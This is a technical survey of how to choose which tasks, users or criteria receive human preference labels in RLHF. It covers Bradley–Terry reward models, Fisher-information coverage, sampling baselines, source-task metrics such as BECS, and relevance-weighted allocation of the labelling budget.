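# Choosing which tasks to put before human raters so that preference labels transfer widely

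## What it means to select tasks as well as comparisons

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their choices between alternatives. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to shape the behaviour of language models. A rater reads two responses to the same request and marks the better one, producing a *preference label*. Developers use many such labels to fit a *reward model*, which can score any response, and then train the language model to give responses that score well. Robots and simulated agents can learn in the same way from comparisons between two stretches of behaviour.

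Human labels are expensive, and a general-purpose assistant does far more kinds of work than raters can look at, so someone has to choose which tasks they see. A label is most useful when it also improves behaviour on tasks that no rater saw. How much careful selection can help depends on what a reward model learns from a single comparison.

### From a comparison to a score

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements on the answers of many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the user preferred that answer. The standard bridge from such choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

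$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $r$ is the reward. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the reward function that makes the raters' actual choices most probable. They usually replace the output layer of a pretrained language model with a "head" that produces a single number. Suppose they train only this head. The reward is then $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is the list of features that the language model computes for a request and a response (4,096 numbers in a model such as Llama 7B) and $\theta$ holds one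 weight per feature. As Liu and colleagues point out, fitting then becomes ordinary logistic regression on the feature difference $z = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$. Each comparison contributes only its $z$ and the rater's verdict.

Two limits of the Bradley–Terry model matter when there are many tasks. First, its scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes a short proof that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so a score of 7 on a poem and 4 on a proof do not show that the poem is better. Second, the model assumes that one number captures each response's quality, that preferences are transitive, and that it makes no difference who does the rating. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that real preferences often violate these assumptions,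 and any selection method based on Bradley–Terry makes the same assumptions.

### Which task, and which pair

Every preference label depends on two decisions. *Task selection* is the choice of which tasks receive labels and how many each one gets. *Pair selection* is the choice of which two responses the rater compares on a given task. Developers ordinarily leave both largely to chance. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual pipeline, in which developers draw prompts at random from a pool, let the model write two responses to each, and send every pair to a labeller.

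Research has varied how prompts are chosen, how the responses to compare are chosen, or both. In Das and colleagues' account of earlier work, Ji and colleagues choose the responses but take the prompts as given, Mehta and colleagues choose the prompt and one response but draw the other response at random, and Muldrew and colleagues choose the prompt and both responses by a rule of thumb. Das and colleagues' own algorithm also chooses both prompts and responses, selecting those about which the current reward model is most uncertain. If a method that chooses both prompts and pairs of responses beats random sampling, the gain may come entirely from the choice of pairs. Isolating the effect of prompt choice requires a comparison that varies how prompts are chosen while keeping the rule for choosing pairs fixed.

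The task also limits what pair selection can do. Two Polish translations of a letter may differ in accuracy or tone, but comparing them won't show how much raters care whether a Rust program compiles. Pair selection and task selection overlap when raters compare responses to different prompts, because choosing a pair then means choosing two tasks. Bradley–Terry regression permits these comparisons, and Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) found in *Reviving The Classics* that they made labelling more efficient.

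### What counts as a task

Researchers use "task" for things of very different sizes. For Das and colleagues, a task is a single prompt. The pool may hold many thousands of prompts and the budget covers a fraction of them, so selection mostly means deciding which to skip.

In other papers, a task is a *domain* or a *criterion*. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected human judgements on 40,476 samples: 18,638 general, 8,857 on code, 8,063 multilingual and 4,918 on science and mathematics (STEM). Choosing a domain also means choosing whom to hire. The STEM raters needed a relevant degree, the code raters needed experience as software engineers, and the multilingual raters had to be fluent in the language. When the task is a criterion, such as helpfulness or brevity, raters can judge the same two responses by several criteria and reach opposite verdicts. Some papers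 treat each *user* as a task, because each person has their own criteria. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) does this to personalise language models.

In work on agents, a task is an *environment*. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) defines a task as a pair $(E, R)$. $E$ describes the world the agent acts in: its states, the available actions, the starting point and the effects of actions. $R$ is a known reward for the job at hand. The person also has a reward $\theta_\star$, unknown to the agent, that stays the same in every task. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, $R$ rewards completing a parallel park, while $\theta_\star$ includes courtesy to others, so a car that parks neatly but boxes in its neighbours does well on $R$ but not on $\theta_\star$. The person here demonstrates good behaviour instead of comparing two attempts, but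 the same difficulty arises. Infinitely many reward functions fit what a person does in any single task, so one task can never identify $\theta_\star$.

### Why a label on one task informs another

*Transfer* is the improvement on one task that comes from labels on another. The *source task* supplies the labels. The *target task* is the one where we want good performance but have few or no labels. Transfer requires the two tasks to have something in common.

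The simplest case is a single set of weights $\theta$ for every prompt, as in Das and colleagues' model. A label on any prompt moves $\theta$, and with it the scores on every other prompt whose feature differences overlap. A looser arrangement gives each task $m$ its own weights but ties them together through a shared representation. Chen and Wang (2024), in *The Power of Active Multi-Task Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write

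$$\theta_m = B\,w_m$$

where $B$ is a table of $d$ rows and $k$ columns common to all tasks, and $w_m$ is a short list of $k$ numbers specific to task $m$. With 4,096 features and $k = 8$, a new task needs eight numbers of its own instead of 4,096, once labels from other tasks have pinned down $B$. Chen and Wang assume in addition that the target's weights are a weighted sum of the source tasks' weights, and they use those coefficients, the relevance weights, to divide the budget. Bose and colleagues apply the same factorisation to users, so that a newcomer's few labels only have to fix a handful of numbers. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) likewise recommends a reward model in which the shared parameters far outnumber the personal ones.

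For users, the evidence so far favours the shared part of this structure. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each user's weights into a population term and a personal deviation. On Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries, the population term alone predicted the choices of people outside the training data 2.9 percentage points more accurately than the pretrained reward model. Deleting every personal term changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, and fitting one to a new user from five comparisons lowered it by about 1.2 points. The method did recover individual tastes that the researchers had planted in synthetic data, so it can detect some, though it could miss weaker or differently encoded ones. Eldagla and colleagues also found a formatting error in the code released with *LoRe*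 that had made rejected responses recognisable by their punctuation. Fixing it reduced held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%. The case for learning a new user's tastes from a few labels is therefore weaker than it looked in 2025.

A domain's name is a surprisingly poor guide to where its labels will help. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on only their code labels and another on only their STEM labels. On the code section of RM-Bench, a test of reward models, the code-only model scored 65.5% and the STEM-only model 68.5%. The gap was wider on the coding section of JudgeBench, 54.8% against 66.7%, even though the code set was nearly twice as large. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause was their instructions, which asked code raters to weigh comments and coding style as well as correctness, while both benchmarks reward only correctness. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family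 of open language models, describes a similar result from preference tuning, where a larger share of code prompts lowered scores on code benchmarks. It attributes this to the fact that a prompt's domain did not reliably match the contrast between the two responses. In terms of the formula, transfer depends on $z$ and the rater's verdict, and a prompt's domain does not determine either.

### Uniform and proportional sampling

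A task selection method should outperform two natural baselines. *Uniform sampling* gives every task the same expected number of labels. *Proportional sampling* draws prompts at random from a pool, so common tasks get more labels than rare ones. Both come from multi-task learning, where the data already exist and researchers choose how often to train on each part. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) calls them equal mixing and examples-proportional mixing.

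Proportional and uniform sampling can distribute labels very differently. The code portion of HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, covers 14 programming languages in roughly the proportions of the ChatGPT conversations that supplied the prompts, with Python at 38.2% and Bash at 1.0%. Out of 1,000 labels, proportional sampling would give Python 382 and Bash 10, while uniform sampling would give each about 71. A common compromise takes the square root of each share and rescales, which here would give Python about 196 labels and Bash about 32.

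The terms are easy to confuse because a procedure's name depends on what counts as a task. Drawing prompts at random with equal probability is uniform sampling if each prompt is a task, but proportional sampling if each domain is a task. Das and colleagues criticise uniform sampling in the sense of drawing random prompts, while Chen and Wang improve on uniform sampling in the sense of drawing equal numbers from each source task. These are different baselines, so evidence that a method beats one is not evidence that it beats the other.

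*Balancing Average and Worst-case Accuracy in Multitask Learning* (2021) observes that proportional sampling tilts a model towards whatever tasks the data over-represent. Still, random sampling can be hard to beat. The *Olmo 3* developers started from a near-uniform random sample of 100,000 examples, which they describe as a strong baseline. They improved on it by running ablations domain by domain and building nine candidate mixes by hand.

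### Covering every direction

It is tempting to label the task that has most in common with all the others. The trouble with this shows up in *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely a set of labels determines the reward model's parameters, direction by direction. Its practical meaning, as Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* puts it, is a floor on error: no unbiased estimate can have a variance below the inverse of the Fisher information. For Bradley–Terry comparisons with linear rewards it is a sum over labels,

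$$I = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i z_i^\top$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the first response wins. A label therefore adds $p(1-p)(z^\top v)^2$ to the information about a direction $v$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest, at one quarter, when the contest is even, and at 95% odds it has dropped to less than a fifth of that. The other factor is the overlap between the comparison and the direction. If there is no overlap, the label adds nothing, however close the contest.

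Suppose a reward model has two weights, one for accuracy and one for courtesy. On task A the two responses differ only in accuracy, so $z = (1,0)$. On task B they differ only in courtesy, so $z = (0,1)$. On task C the more accurate response is always also the more courteous one, so $z = (1,1)$. C overlaps with both A and B, which don't overlap with each other, so choosing the task most related to the others means choosing C.

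Suppose the rule then picks C again. Labels on C depend only on the sum of the two weights. Weights of $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,2)$ both predict a reward difference of 1 on C, but they predict opposite preferences on A and on B. No number of labels on C can determine the weights' component along $(1,-1)$, because that direction is orthogonal to C. One label each on A and B provides information about both weights. Two yes-or-no answers don't determine the weights, but enough labels on A and B would. The table gives the variance of the estimated reward difference on each task, using the large-sample formula and assuming even odds throughout. Replacing each label with a thousand would divide every finite variance by a thousand.

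| Where the two labels go | Variance on A | Variance on B | Variance on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and C | unlimited | unlimited | 2 |
| A and B | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| A and C | 4 | 8 | 4 |

C is a good choice for one of the two labels, and if only C mattered, both labels should go to it. But if A and B matter too, the selected tasks must together cover every direction that A, B and C depend on. Choosing tasks because they are related to the others does not ensure this.

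Each label adds information along one direction, so fewer than 4,096 labels leave at least one direction of a 4,096-feature reward head with no information. Shen and colleagues add a prior term to the information matrix, which keeps its determinant nonzero even then. A shared representation helps more, because when $B$ is known and $k = 8$, the labels need to cover only eight directions.

Random sampling can fail in the same way as the most-related rule. Das and colleagues prove this with a pool of $N$ prompts in which all but one have $z = (1,0)$ and the remaining one has $z = (-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$. They choose the true weights so that the same response is better, by the same margin, on every prompt. If the budget $T$ is much smaller than $N$, random draws will probably miss the odd prompt. The fitted model then puts all its weight on the first feature and picks the wrong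 response on that prompt. If the margin is large enough, this happens with probability at least $1 - 2T/N$. The proof measures performance on the worst prompt in the pool, and the same mistake would barely change an average over all $N$ prompts.

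## Deciding which tasks the labels should serve

Whoever runs the labelling has to decide first how much a mistake on one rare prompt, like the odd one in Das and colleagues' proof, should count. The answer changes which tasks are worth labelling, and no selection method can provide it.

### Four goals

Let $L_t$ be the loss on task $t$ after training. The narrowest goal is a small loss on one known target task, and any source task that informs the target will do. A developer with many tasks can instead minimise the average loss over expected use, $\sum_t p_t L_t$, where $p_t$ is the share of requests that belong to task $t$. Minimising the worst-case loss, $\max_t L_t$, means directing labels to whichever task has the highest loss. The most demanding goal is to recover the person's whole reward, with accurate weights in every direction, and Amin and colleagues choose environments for this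 purpose. Full recovery helps with tasks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as they depend on the same features, but it also uses labels on directions that may never matter.

Suppose 60% of an assistant's requests are for emails, 35% are for spreadsheet formulas and 5% are questions about medicines. Allocation X leaves losses of 0.02 on emails, 0.02 on spreadsheets and 0.20 on medicines, an average of 0.029. Allocation Y leaves a loss of 0.08 on all three. X has a much lower average loss than Y but a higher worst-case loss. Its average would stay lower until medicines made up a third of all requests. But request counts don't measure how much harm a wrong answer could do. If a developer counts each medicine question ten times because the potential harm is greater, the averages become 0.082 for X and 0.080 for Y.

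The goal also determines which simple sampling rule is best. Suppose that labels on one task don't help the others, and that the loss on each task is 10 divided by the number of labels it receives. With 1,000 labels to spend, the common rules give these results:

| Rule | Emails | Spreadsheets | Medicines | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 333 | 333 | 333 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
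| Proportional | 600 | 350 | 50 | 0.030 | 0.200 |
| Square root of share | 487 | 372 | 141 | 0.025 | 0.071 |

For average use, proportional sampling only ties with uniform sampling here, because the 600th label on emails adds so little. Under these assumptions, the square-root rule is the best possible for the average, and uniform sampling is the best possible for the worst case. Transfer makes the calculation more complicated, since one label can then serve several tasks.

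### A short task that stands in for a long one

Even when developers know which task they are targeting, they may prefer to collect feedback on another because the target takes too long. Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, tried this with people building a model aeroplane. A robot that anticipates a worker's next step can fetch the right tool, but workers prefer to do the steps in different orders. Nineteen students each built the aeroplane, which took 17 steps and 8.81 minutes on average, and did a six-step task the researchers had designed by hand, which took 3.83 minutes. From the order of steps in the short task, the researchers inferred how much weight each person gave to features such as keeping the same tool or leaving strenuous steps until last, then used those weights to predict the person's next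 step on the aeroplane.

The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for picking at random among the available steps. But random weights on the same features reached 82.8%. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the features and the constraints on the order of assembly, and the preferences each person revealed in the short task added about four percentage points. The short task also missed some preferences. One participant apparently left the propeller hub until the end for fear of breaking the propellers, which the short task's features did not cover.

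Designing such a task by hand takes trial and error. Nemlekar, Sivagnanadasan and colleagues (2024) automated the choice in *Selecting Source Tasks for Transfer Learning of Human Preferences*. They used two metrics, one for choosing tasks that help recover the person's reward and one for choosing tasks that serve a single target task. The feedback is again a demonstrated sequence of actions instead of a preference label. The reward is linear, $R_w(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$, with the same features $\phi$ in the source and target tasks.

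Their illustration is a robot that guides people across a map. Each yellow cell costs 2 units of money and every other cell costs 1 unit of time. A person with weights of 0.8 on time and 0.2 on money minds delay more than expense, and so pays to save time. Many other weights would lead to the same path. Nemlekar and colleagues call the set of weights that produce the same behaviour on a task $M$ a *behavioural equivalence class*:

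$$\mathrm{BEC}(w \mid M) = \{\hat w \in W : \mu_{\hat w} = \mu_w \text{ in } M\}$$

$W$ is the set of all weights $w$ a person might have, and $\mu_w$ contains the feature totals, here time and money, of the best behaviour under $w$. A demonstration reveals only which class the person belongs to, not which weights they have within that class.

*Information gain* measures how finely a source task $M_S$ divides people up. If it splits $W$ into $k$ classes and class $i$ holds a proportion $P_i$ of the weights, the information gain is the entropy

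$$H(M_S) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} P_i \log_2 P_i$$

One candidate map forces everybody along the same path. On another, all the paths take the same time and money. Both have a single class and an information gain of zero, so we learn nothing by watching people use them. A third map lets people spend either time or money, which splits the weights into two classes.

*Behavioural equivalence classes similarity* (BECS) asks only whether the source task draws the distinctions that the target $M_T$ needs:

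$$\mathrm{BECS}(M_S, M_T) = \frac{1}{|W|} \sum_{w \in W} \frac{|\mathrm{BEC}(w \mid M_S) \cap \mathrm{BEC}(w \mid M_T)|}{|\mathrm{BEC}(w \mid M_S)|}$$

For each possible person, the fraction is the chance that weights picked from their class in the source task would also reproduce their behaviour in the target task. On the third map, the robot might infer weights of 0.8 and 0.9 for someone whose true weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The estimated weight for money is badly wrong, but the error does no harm on the target map because both sets of weights lead to the same path.

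This is why a shorter source task can serve a fixed target just as well as a longer one. Suppose the possible weights lie along a line and the target divides them in half. A source task that divides them at the same midpoint has an information gain of 1 bit and a BECS of 1. A source task with three equal classes has a higher information gain, 1.58 bits, but its BECS is only 0.83 because its middle class straddles the target's boundary. Finer distinctions generally require more choices, and so a longer demonstration, but they don't help with this target. Nemlekar and colleagues recommend the shortest task with the highest BECS when the target is fixed, and the shortest of the most informative tasks when the target will change but the features will not.

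In their simulations, the ranking of source tasks depended heavily on the target. Across 512 source tasks and 128 targets, information gain explained 93% of the variation in average prediction accuracy, so it is a good guide when the targets are varied. But for one ten-action target, a two-action source task gave better predictions than a more informative four-action one. The four-action task had the higher BECS on a second target (0.98 against 0.77), while the two-action task had the higher BECS on a third (1.00 against 0.94).

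The tests with people were smaller. In an online study, 22 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk assembled a satellite in a 14-action game. They also played two six-action source tasks, the best and the worst of 256 candidates by information gain. Weights learned from the best task predicted 42% of the participants' actions on the satellite, compared with 36% for the worst ($p = 0.048$). The worst task was a weak baseline because it allowed only one order of actions, so it could not reveal any participant's preferences. Nemlekar and colleagues attribute the low overall accuracy to participants who demonstrated poorly or changed their preferences between tasks.

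The second study was a fairer test because both source tasks let people do the actions in any order. Nineteen students built a model aeroplane in 17 actions while a robot arm handed them parts and tools, and also did two six-action tasks chosen from 600 candidates. One had a BECS of 0.47 and the other 0.15. Predictions were correct 81% of the time with the high-scoring task and 75% with the low-scoring one ($p = 0.020$). In the low-scoring task, every action that used the same tool also used the same part, so the robot couldn't learn whether a person preferred to keep the same tool or the same part. The same problem arises in comparisons where the more accurate response is always the more courteous one. The high-scoring task included pairs of actions that shared a tool but not a part. It also left out one of the four basic types of action, which someone designing the task by hand would probably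 have kept for variety.

The two studies show that both metrics can be used to distinguish a good source task from a bad one. But neither study included a source task picked at random, so a random six-action task might have done nearly as well as the chosen one.

### Knowing the target in advance

A year earlier, *Active Representation Learning for General Task Space with Applications in Robotics* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) had compared selecting tasks for a known target with selecting them for no particular target. Its learner predicts numbers and uses no preference labels, but it assumes that many tasks share a representation with few dimensions, as Chen and Wang later did for preferences. The algorithm first samples source tasks in all directions to roughly estimate the representation, then concentrates on a small set of tasks that covers it evenly. The *target-agnostic* version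 stops there, while the *target-aware* version goes on to take most of its samples from the source tasks that best predict the target.

Chen and colleagues measured how much data each version needed to match passive sampling, which does not adapt its choice of source tasks. On synthetic data from a linear model, the target-aware version needed 38.7% as much data as passive sampling, and the target-agnostic version needed 51.6%. The figures were 38.7% and 45.2% with nonlinear input features, and 32.0% and 68.0% with a small neural network as the shared representation. The paper's reported saving of "up to 68%" is the target-aware version's saving over passive sampling on the neural network.

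Those savings came from runs with 8,000 target samples. With only 800, selection on the neural network gave no advantage until the very end of training. Preference projects usually look for source tasks because target labels are scarce, so the 800-sample runs are closer to their situation.

Knowing the target does not always help. Chen and colleagues derived upper bounds on the number of samples each approach needs, which depend on the dimensions of the shared representation (4 in the synthetic data) and the task space (80). When there is a single target and the source tasks cover some directions much more weakly than others, the bounds for target-aware, target-agnostic and passive sampling are in the ratio 4:16:320, ignoring constants and common factors. When the targets are spread evenly over the representation, the ratio is 64:16:80, so target-agnostic sampling has the lowest bound. Because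 these are only upper bounds, they suggest how the approaches rank but not how many samples one would save over another. The learner also can't tell beforehand whether its targets are evenly spread.

### When the tasks are people

If each user counts as a task, the choice of goal becomes a question of fairness. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, divide one labelling budget among *personas*, which are profiles of individual users. A language model first guesses which of two responses each persona would prefer, on several hundred prompts. Labels from the personas then replace a fifth of the guesses. A persona's utility $U_i$ is one minus the average squared error over all its comparisons, where a labelled comparison counts as zero error. The method, called WAPA, chooses the set of labels $S$ that maximises

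$$J(S) = \sum_i w_i\, h_\rho\big(U_i(S) + \varepsilon\big), \qquad h_\rho(u) = \frac{u^\rho}{\rho}$$

with $\log u$ in place of $u^\rho/\rho$ when $\rho = 0$. Two settings express the developer's priorities. The weight $w_i$ is $\gamma$ times larger for members of a chosen priority group. The exponent $\rho$ controls how much extra a gain counts when it goes to someone whose preferences the data represent poorly. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\rho = 1$ the goal is the plain average. Ding and colleagues prove that if one allocation is uniquely best for the worst-off persona, a sufficiently negative $\rho$ will select it whatever the weights.

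Lowering the exponent $\rho$ therefore moves the score from the average toward the worst case, but $\rho$ has to fall a long way. If utility is one minus the loss, the weights are the shares of use, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 as in the paper, X scores higher than Y until $\rho$ falls below about −30. The paper's experiments go no lower than −5.

WAPA adds labels one at a time, always taking the comparison with the largest estimated gain, which is roughly

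$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M} \times w_i \times (U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho - 1}$$

where $M$ is the number of prompts and $s_{ij}$ is the expected squared error of the guess for persona $i$ on prompt $j$. WAPA estimates $s_{ij}$ from the guesses of three other language models. It is largest where they contradict the first model's confident guess. At $\rho = -5$, a persona with a utility of 0.77 gets about 26% more priority than one at 0.82, while membership of the priority group at $\gamma = 2$ doubles it.

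A proof with two people shows why a developer might want such weights. Suppose the two people's utilities are 0.6 and 0.3, and there is one label to give, which would raise either person's utility to 1. Labelling the second person's comparison raises the average to 0.8, while labelling the first person's raises it only to 0.65. Maximising the average therefore always leaves the first person at 0.6, even if the application exists mainly to serve that person. Ding and colleagues also prove that if the budget is enough to meet minimum standards for several separate groups, some choice of weights leads to an allocation that meets them.

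The table gives utilities, in per cent, for the African personas in Roleplay, a dataset of synthetic users. The priority group is a random tenth of the personas.

| How labels were chosen | All personas | Lowest tenth | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 81.87 | 77.05 | 80.96 |
| At random | 85.53 | 81.81 | 84.87 |
| WAPA, plain average ($\gamma = 1$, $\rho = 1$) | 90.38 | 87.53 | 90.39 |
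| WAPA, with priorities ($\gamma = 2$, $\rho = -5$) | 90.24 | 87.11 | 94.43 |

WAPA also beat four other active methods in this collection and in the three other main ones. But its lead over random labels comes from choosing people and comparisons together. The last two rows better isolate the effect of how labels are divided among people, because they score individual comparisons in the same way and differ only in whose gains count for more. The priorities raised the priority group's utility by four points, with little loss to everyone else. They did not help the lowest tenth, whose utility fell slightly here and in most of the other collections. Lowering $\rho$ from 1 to −5 without a priority group raised the lowest tenth's utility by at most 0.29 points. A likely reason for the small gain is that the plain average already favours these personas, since a label corrects most where the guesses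 are worst.

Much of the difference disappeared in training. Ding and colleagues trained a language model on each set of labels and measured how well it predicted preferences on new prompts. For the African personas, average utility was 83.36% with no labels from the personas, 84.07% with a random fifth, 84.77% with the fifth WAPA chose under the priority settings, and 85.01% with every label. Choosing labels with WAPA rather than at random therefore still helped a little. Ding and colleagues report that WAPA recovered 75–86% of the benefit of full labelling, but the full benefit here was only 1.65 points. Whose interests the developer put first hardly mattered after training. In the two collections where they varied these priorities before training, no measure changed by more than 0.13 points across four settings.

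A language model also supplied the Roleplay preferences, so they did not come from real users. On OpinionQA, which records real people's survey answers, WAPA again had the best average result in all four US regions. In the South, though, a simpler rule based on disagreement between models worked better for the priority group. Ding and colleagues did not train a model on those data.

### When the tasks are criteria

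Each additional criterion by which raters judge a pair of responses takes more of their time. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) treat every combination of a pair and a criterion as a separate question. Under their method, OGC-DPO, raters may judge whether one response is safer than another without ever judging which is more helpful. They aim to train a single model that improves on every criterion.

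The score for asking about pair $z$ under criterion $k$ is

$$u_k(z) = |q(z) - p_k(z)| \cdot \lVert \phi(z) \rVert_{V_k^{-1}}$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the model being trained currently gives to the first response being better, and $p_k$ is a small auxiliary model's estimate of the probability that a rater would judge it better under criterion $k$. If $q$ is 0.7 and the estimates are 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.6, so the harmlessness label should change the model far more. The second factor measures how new the change would be. The vector $\phi$ is the direction in which a label on this pair would push the model's parameters, and the matrix $V_k$ records the directions that earlier labels on criterion $k$ have covered. Each criterion has its own matrix, so a direction already covered for helpfulness can still be new for harmlessness.

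The first round divides its budget evenly among the criteria and picks pairs at random to give the auxiliary models data to learn from. After that, no criterion is guaranteed a share of the budget. OGC-DPO repeatedly takes the highest-scoring question, which greedily increases the sum of the criteria's coverage. It therefore does not directly optimise either the average reward or the worst reward, although Vu and colleagues report both.

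They trained three small language models on three datasets, with 1,800 labels per run. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which has two criteria, choosing questions with OGC-DPO instead of at random raised Qwen3.5-9B's average reward from 9.37 to 10.72 and its reward on the weaker criterion from 5.43 to 6.74. Llama-3.2-3B's average rose only from 8.27 to 8.71, but its reward on the weaker criterion rose from 3.79 to 7.66. The gains were smaller with more criteria. On HelpSteer, which has five, Qwen averaged 69.55 with OGC-DPO and 69.46 with random questions, a difference smaller than the spread between evaluation runs. OGC-DPO still had the highest average in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and the highest worst-criterion reward in seven.

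Random questions are the most informative baseline. The two other active methods, including Das and colleagues', had the same number of labels but asked about every criterion on each pair they chose, so with five criteria they covered only a fifth as many pairs. Both did worse than random questions on PKU-SafeRLHF with Qwen. But the comparison with random questions varies both the choice of pairs and the choice of criteria, so it doesn't show how much the choice of criteria contributed.

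Pairs on which the criteria disagree appear to be worth keeping, though some earlier methods discard them as noise. When Vu and colleagues excluded these pairs, the average reward fell in all nine combinations. A model's preference cannot match both labels on such a pair, so the model should still learn something from at least one of them. Conflicts made up 50–60% of the pairs that OGC-DPO chose on PKU-SafeRLHF. Two finished models' answers to a request for a politician's home address illustrate such a conflict. One model gave what it presented as the address, and the other refused. The first answer scored higher on helpfulness but far lower on harmlessness.

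The same reward models replaced human raters throughout and scored the results, so human labels might produce smaller gains. The way the budget is calculated may also overstate the method's advantage. It counts every judgement in full, even when the rater has already read both responses to answer a question about another criterion. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that if a rater can judge all five criteria in one reading with little more effort than judging one, it would make more sense to budget by the number of response pairs.

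## Dividing the label budget by each task's relevance to a target

Suppose a developer wants an assistant that reviews tenancy agreements, but the lawyers who could rate its work have little time, and labels on other tasks are easier to get. If the reward for reviewing agreements equals 0.6 times the reward for editing business letters plus 0.4 times the reward for summarising contracts, the developer can estimate it from labels on those two tasks. The numbers 0.6 and 0.4 are *relevance weights*. An error in the letters reward carries over to the target at 60% of its size, and an error in the contracts reward at 40%, so the letters reward needs the more precise estimate. Three papers show how to divide a label budget using relevance weights, at first for tasks that involve predicting a number and later for preference labels.

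### From squared weights to absolute ones

Chen, Du and Jamieson (2022), in *Active Multi-Task Representation Learning*, introduced the weights. Their learner has a few examples of the target task and unlimited access to $M$ source tasks. One of their examples is writing captions for an unusual kind of image, where each source task is a Wikipedia search term that returns images with captions. Like Chen and Wang after them, they give each task $m$ a list of $k$ numbers $w_m$ on top of a shared representation. They also assume that the source tasks between them cover all $k$ dimensions. The target's list is then a weighted sum of the others:

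$$w_{\text{target}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \nu_m w_m$$

If there are more source tasks than dimensions, many sets of weights $\nu$ satisfy this equation. Chen, Du and Jamieson choose the set with the smallest sum of squares and sample each source task in proportion to $\nu_m^2$. In the best case, where one source task is identical to the target and the rest are irrelevant to it, this method's bound on the number of samples is $M$ times smaller than the bound for uniform sampling.

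The weights are unknown at the start, so the algorithm estimates them in rounds. It first draws an equal number of samples from every source task and estimates the weights, then samples again according to those estimates, and repeats. Every task gets a minimum number of samples in each round, because otherwise errors in one round's weights would carry over into the next.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Active Multi-Task Representation Learning via Lasso*, showed that squaring the weights is a mistake. If $n_m$ is the number of samples from task $m$, the part of the error bound that depends on the allocation is

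$$V = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\nu_m^2}{n_m}$$

One more sample on task $m$ lowers $V$ by about $\nu_m^2/n_m^2$. The best allocation makes this reduction equal across tasks, so $n_m$ should be proportional to $|\nu_m|$. With $N$ samples in total, $V$ is then $\lVert\nu\rVert_1^2/N$, where $\lVert\nu\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The squared rule gives $s\lVert\nu\rVert_2^2/N$, where $s$ is the number of tasks with a nonzero weight and $\lVert\nu\rVert_2^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Uniform sampling gives $M\lVert\nu\rVert_2^2/N$. So if every task has some weight, however small, and there is no minimum per task, the squared rule gives the same $V$ as uniform sampling. In an example from Wang and colleagues with 20 tasks, one weight is 0.97 and the others are 0.05. $V$ is then $20/N$ under both the squared rule and uniform sampling, but only $3.9/N$ under the absolute rule.

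They also choose the weights with the smallest sum of absolute values instead. At most $k$ of these weights are nonzero, whereas minimising the sum of squares tends to give every task a little weight. Using fewer tasks helps when each one takes a lot of work to set up. In robotics, building a test environment can take weeks, but collecting data in it is then quick. Preference labelling is similar when a new domain requires recruiting and training specialist raters.

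Both papers ran their experiments on images of handwritten digits with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur. Each task is to say whether an image with one kind of corruption shows a particular digit, which makes 160 tasks. Each task served in turn as the target, with the 150 tasks that used other corruptions as sources. The squared rule beat uniform sampling by 1.1 percentage points of average accuracy with a linear representation and by 0.68 points with a small neural network. The absolute rule beat the squared rule by 0.54 points with a linear representation. In that comparison, the squared rule's accuracy was 92.6%, compared with 90% for always answering "no". When Wang and colleagues allowed only ten source tasks after the first round, choosing them by weight beat choosing them at random by 2.2 points.

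### Carrying the rule over to preference labels

Chen and Wang replaced the numerical targets with Bradley–Terry comparisons. They keep the shared subspace of $k$ dimensions, with rewards that are linear in $d$ known features, and again assume that the target's reward weights are a weighted sum of the sources':

$$\theta_\star = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \nu_m \theta_m$$

A relevance weight can be negative. For example, labels from people who like long answers are informative about someone who likes short ones. Only the absolute value of the weight matters for dividing the budget.

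Their last major assumption concerns Fisher information. Let $E_m$ be the average information from one comparison on task $m$. There must be a common reference $E$ and constants $C_1 \le 1 \le C_2$ such that

$$C_1 E \preceq E_m \preceq C_2 E \quad \text{for every task } m$$

In words, a label on any task must tell us roughly as much about each direction as a label on any other task.

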